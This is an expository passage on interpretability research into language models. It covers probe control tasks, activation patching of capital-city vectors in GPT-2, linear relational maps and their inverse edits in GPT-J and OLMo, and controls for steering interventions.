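One control for a probe is to compare its results with those from static vectors. Another is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed and Sommerauer adapted for properties such as flying. In the original version, each word in the vocabulary gets one random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels well only by memorizing each word's label, so selectivity here measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds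 what it could achieve by memorizing.

The control a probe needs depends on which shortcut is available. A control that gives single names random labels matters most when the same words occur in training and testing. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names, and a probe can't guess a random label for a name it has never seen. Memorizing single names therefore can't explain their scores. Memorizing each country's position can explain a large part of them, but the random-label control would not reveal this.

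Even a readout that passes every control shows only that the information is present. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) give a clear case of a model that had the information but did not use it. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. A linear readout of the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here *England*, gave the true answer 54% of the time.

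Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. Editing a language model's vectors towards a different bias shifted the structures that the model preferred. The same vectors also encoded an error signal that could have driven learning from the examples in a prompt, but the model did not use it to produce its output.

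Only an intervention, which changes information inside a model, can show that the model uses that information. Barenholtz leaves interventions out of the comparison because static vectors alone produce no output.

### Moving a vector from Poland to China

A transformer builds up its answer by addition. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, a small neural network that processes one token's vector at a time and adds its output to that vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested whether one of these added vectors could work like the offset from a country to its capital. They used GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 24 layers, and proceeded as follows:

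1. They asked the model for the capital of Poland, after one example about another country.
2. After every layer, they converted the current vector into the word it would produce if the model stopped there. After layer 18 this was *Poland*, and after layer 19 it was *Warsaw*.
3. They saved the vector that the feed-forward network in layer 19 had added.
4. They gave the model text with no connection to capitals, such as *table mug free China* over and over, stopping where *China* would come next. In the last six layers, they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks with the saved vector.

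In this example, the model's top word became *Beijing*. Across all the countries and territories tested, the right capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. A vector saved from a question about capital letters produced the capitalized word 53.5% of the time, while one saved from a question about the past tense produced the right form 7.8% of the time.

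These success rates are modest, but they came from a single vector taken from a single example, and the new text gave no hint of the relation. In 37% of the cases with countries, the vector had no real effect. Sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A constant vector that encodes only "capital city" would explain this error. The neural network of Gupta, Boleda and Padó made a similar one when it gave Riyadh as the capital of Qatar. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capital letters but had weaker effects on capital cities and the past tense.

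The vectors matter only when the model has to recall something. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model could copy it, and Merullo and colleagues could remove many feed-forward networks with little loss of accuracy. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of these networks lowered accuracy by 17% on a copying task and by 73%, to almost nothing, on a version that required changing the word first.

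They also looked at three relations that are not one-to-one: animals and their categories, people and their nationalities, and countries and their languages. GPT-2 Medium answered over 70% of the questions about nationality and language correctly. But they never saw a stage where the subject itself was the top word, as *Poland* was after layer 18, so the model seems to reach these answers another way. These are also relations on which offsets between static vectors fail, although the evidence here comes from reading the layers, not from moving vectors.

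Offsets between hidden states also work better when they are computed in the right subspace. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested sums such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* on Llama-2-7B. The nearest neighbour was right 47% of the time with the raw hidden states, and 80% of the time after they transformed the states with weights from the model's own components that copy word meanings. This is still a readout, but its weights did not come from labelled examples.

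### A linear map for each relation

A constant offset can't send two different things to the same answer, but a matrix can. If *W* is a matrix and *b* a constant vector, two subjects $s_1$ and $s_2$ get the same answer whenever

$$Ws_1+b=Ws_2+b,\quad\text{that is,}\quad W(s_1-s_2)=0$$

The matrix only has to discard whatever distinguishes the two subjects. For the relation between musicians and instruments, it can discard everything about two trumpeters except that they play the trumpet.

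Hernandez and colleagues looked for such maps in GPT-J, for 47 relations with over 10,000 facts. They did not train the maps on labels. They took the hidden state *s* at the subject's last token and measured how much each number in the final hidden state, from which the model produces its next token, changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian. Averaging it over eight examples gives *W*, and the approximation is

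$$o\approx\beta Ws+b$$

where *o* is the final hidden state and β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for a tendency of the averaged rates to be too small.

They tested only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and counted how often the map predicted the same next token as the full model. The average over relations was 59%. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects. A constant offset matched it less often, so the matrix improves the predictions. The clearest failure was the relation between companies and their chief executives. GPT-J named the right person for dozens of companies, yet no linear method matched its output more than 6% of the time.

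The intervention runs the map backwards. To make GPT-J treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, they took the final hidden state *o*′ for a real guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed the state for Miles Davis by

$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

An exact inverse would magnify noise in the directions that *W* shrinks almost to zero, so they inverted only *W*'s strongest directions. When they ran the rest of the model, it continued "Miles Davis plays the" with *guitar* instead of *trumpet*. On average over the relations, such edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time.

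This is good evidence that the model uses the directions the map identifies. The edits worked about as well as replacing the whole state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, and better than inserting *o*′ itself, so they did not simply write the answer into the model. The 81% is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximize the effect. It is also higher than the 59% for prediction, presumably because the layers after the edit can correct errors in a linear approximation.

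### Which relations have a linear map

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain some of the differences between relations. They fitted such maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model. The maps agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Agreement was also low for mothers and chief executives. In these three relations, nearly every subject has its own answer, and there are hundreds of possible answers.

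They attribute the rest of the variation to how prominent the answer is in the subject's hidden state before the model is asked for it. A country's name brings its capital to mind, for example, but few people are known for their fathers. To measure this prominence, they put each name before the phrase "is known for" and checked how highly a linear readout of the name's hidden state ranked the answer that the model would later give. Although this readout used no examples of the relation, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

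Part of this may come from the training text. Maps also worked better for relations whose answers occur in more of OLMo's training documents (rank correlation 0.57) or occur with the subject in more of them (0.46). Static vectors also depend on co-occurrence, but within a few words rather than a whole document.

Some of the good scores are misleading because these tests check only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with *University*, which a map can predict without information about the person. Contextual processing also reduces the problem of shared names but doesn't remove it. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their readout to the actor Barry Sobel, its top words included *Jewish* and *Israel*, which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

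It is also doubtful whether each map represents its own relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied every map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties shared by several relations. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract the property "country of something".

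Rohweder and colleagues took the maps apart in a different way. They combined the constant *b* from one relation with the subject term β*Ws* from another relation with the same subjects, and decoded the sum. The countries in this test all have a capital that is not their largest city. The table gives the number of right answers for the relation that supplied the constant:

| Relation of the constant | Subjects | Its own subject term | The other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
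|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals still led to 12 capitals when combined with the subject term for largest cities. The constant apparently selects the relation, while the subject term supplies facts about the country that several relations can use. This agrees with the broad properties that Christ and colleagues found. However, the numbers are small, and the experiment recombines parts of an approximation without changing OLMo's own answers.

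The matrix and the constant may contribute in different proportions for grammar. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the constant and found that the matrix alone did nearly as well for word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7B. The study did not test whether the models use these maps.

### What makes an intervention convincing

A changed answer is not always evidence that the model uses the property in question. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a push close to the output can simply favour a particular word. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes controls for the first problem, in a study of the direction that separates one language from another in a model's hidden states. One edit adds some of this direction to the hidden state *h*. Another removes it:

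$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here *d* is a unit vector along the direction, and μ is a reference state. The edit sets the component along *d* to its reference value and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. For comparison, the researchers add random vectors of the same length as the first edit. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certainly close to perpendicular to *d*, so if adding one has the same effect, the direction was not the cause.

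The second problem affects *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers found directions for the relative positions of objects and added them at the last token, just before the model answered where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases, and in all 200 cases for *above* and *below*. The researchers conclude that the model uses this spatial representation. But adding a vector at that point might only make the word *above* more likely, without changing any internal representation of where the objects are.

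The effect of a direction can also depend on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model answer yes more often to simple factual questions. Adding the same direction in the middle of some longer conversations could have the opposite effect. Unlike a static vector, which is the same in every context, a direction in a language model needs testing in each kind of context where it will be used.

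There is much less evidence that language models use the places and dates they encode than there is for capitals or musical instruments. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose activity follows time or location. They fixed one of the time neurons at various values while the model completed prompts ending with a famous song, film or book that "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all the examples shown. Fixing nine other neurons from the same layer did not have this effect. Switching off a location neuron made the model worse at predicting *Europe* after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in".

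These tests show that the neurons affect some predictions about dates and places, but they don't show that the model uses a map. A more informative experiment would shift a city's hidden state north along the readout's latitude direction, then ask the model about the city's climate, its neighbours and its distance from other cities. If the model uses the direction as a position, all these answers should change together. If the direction only reflects which country the city is in, the answers should stay the same for small shifts and then jump to those for another country.
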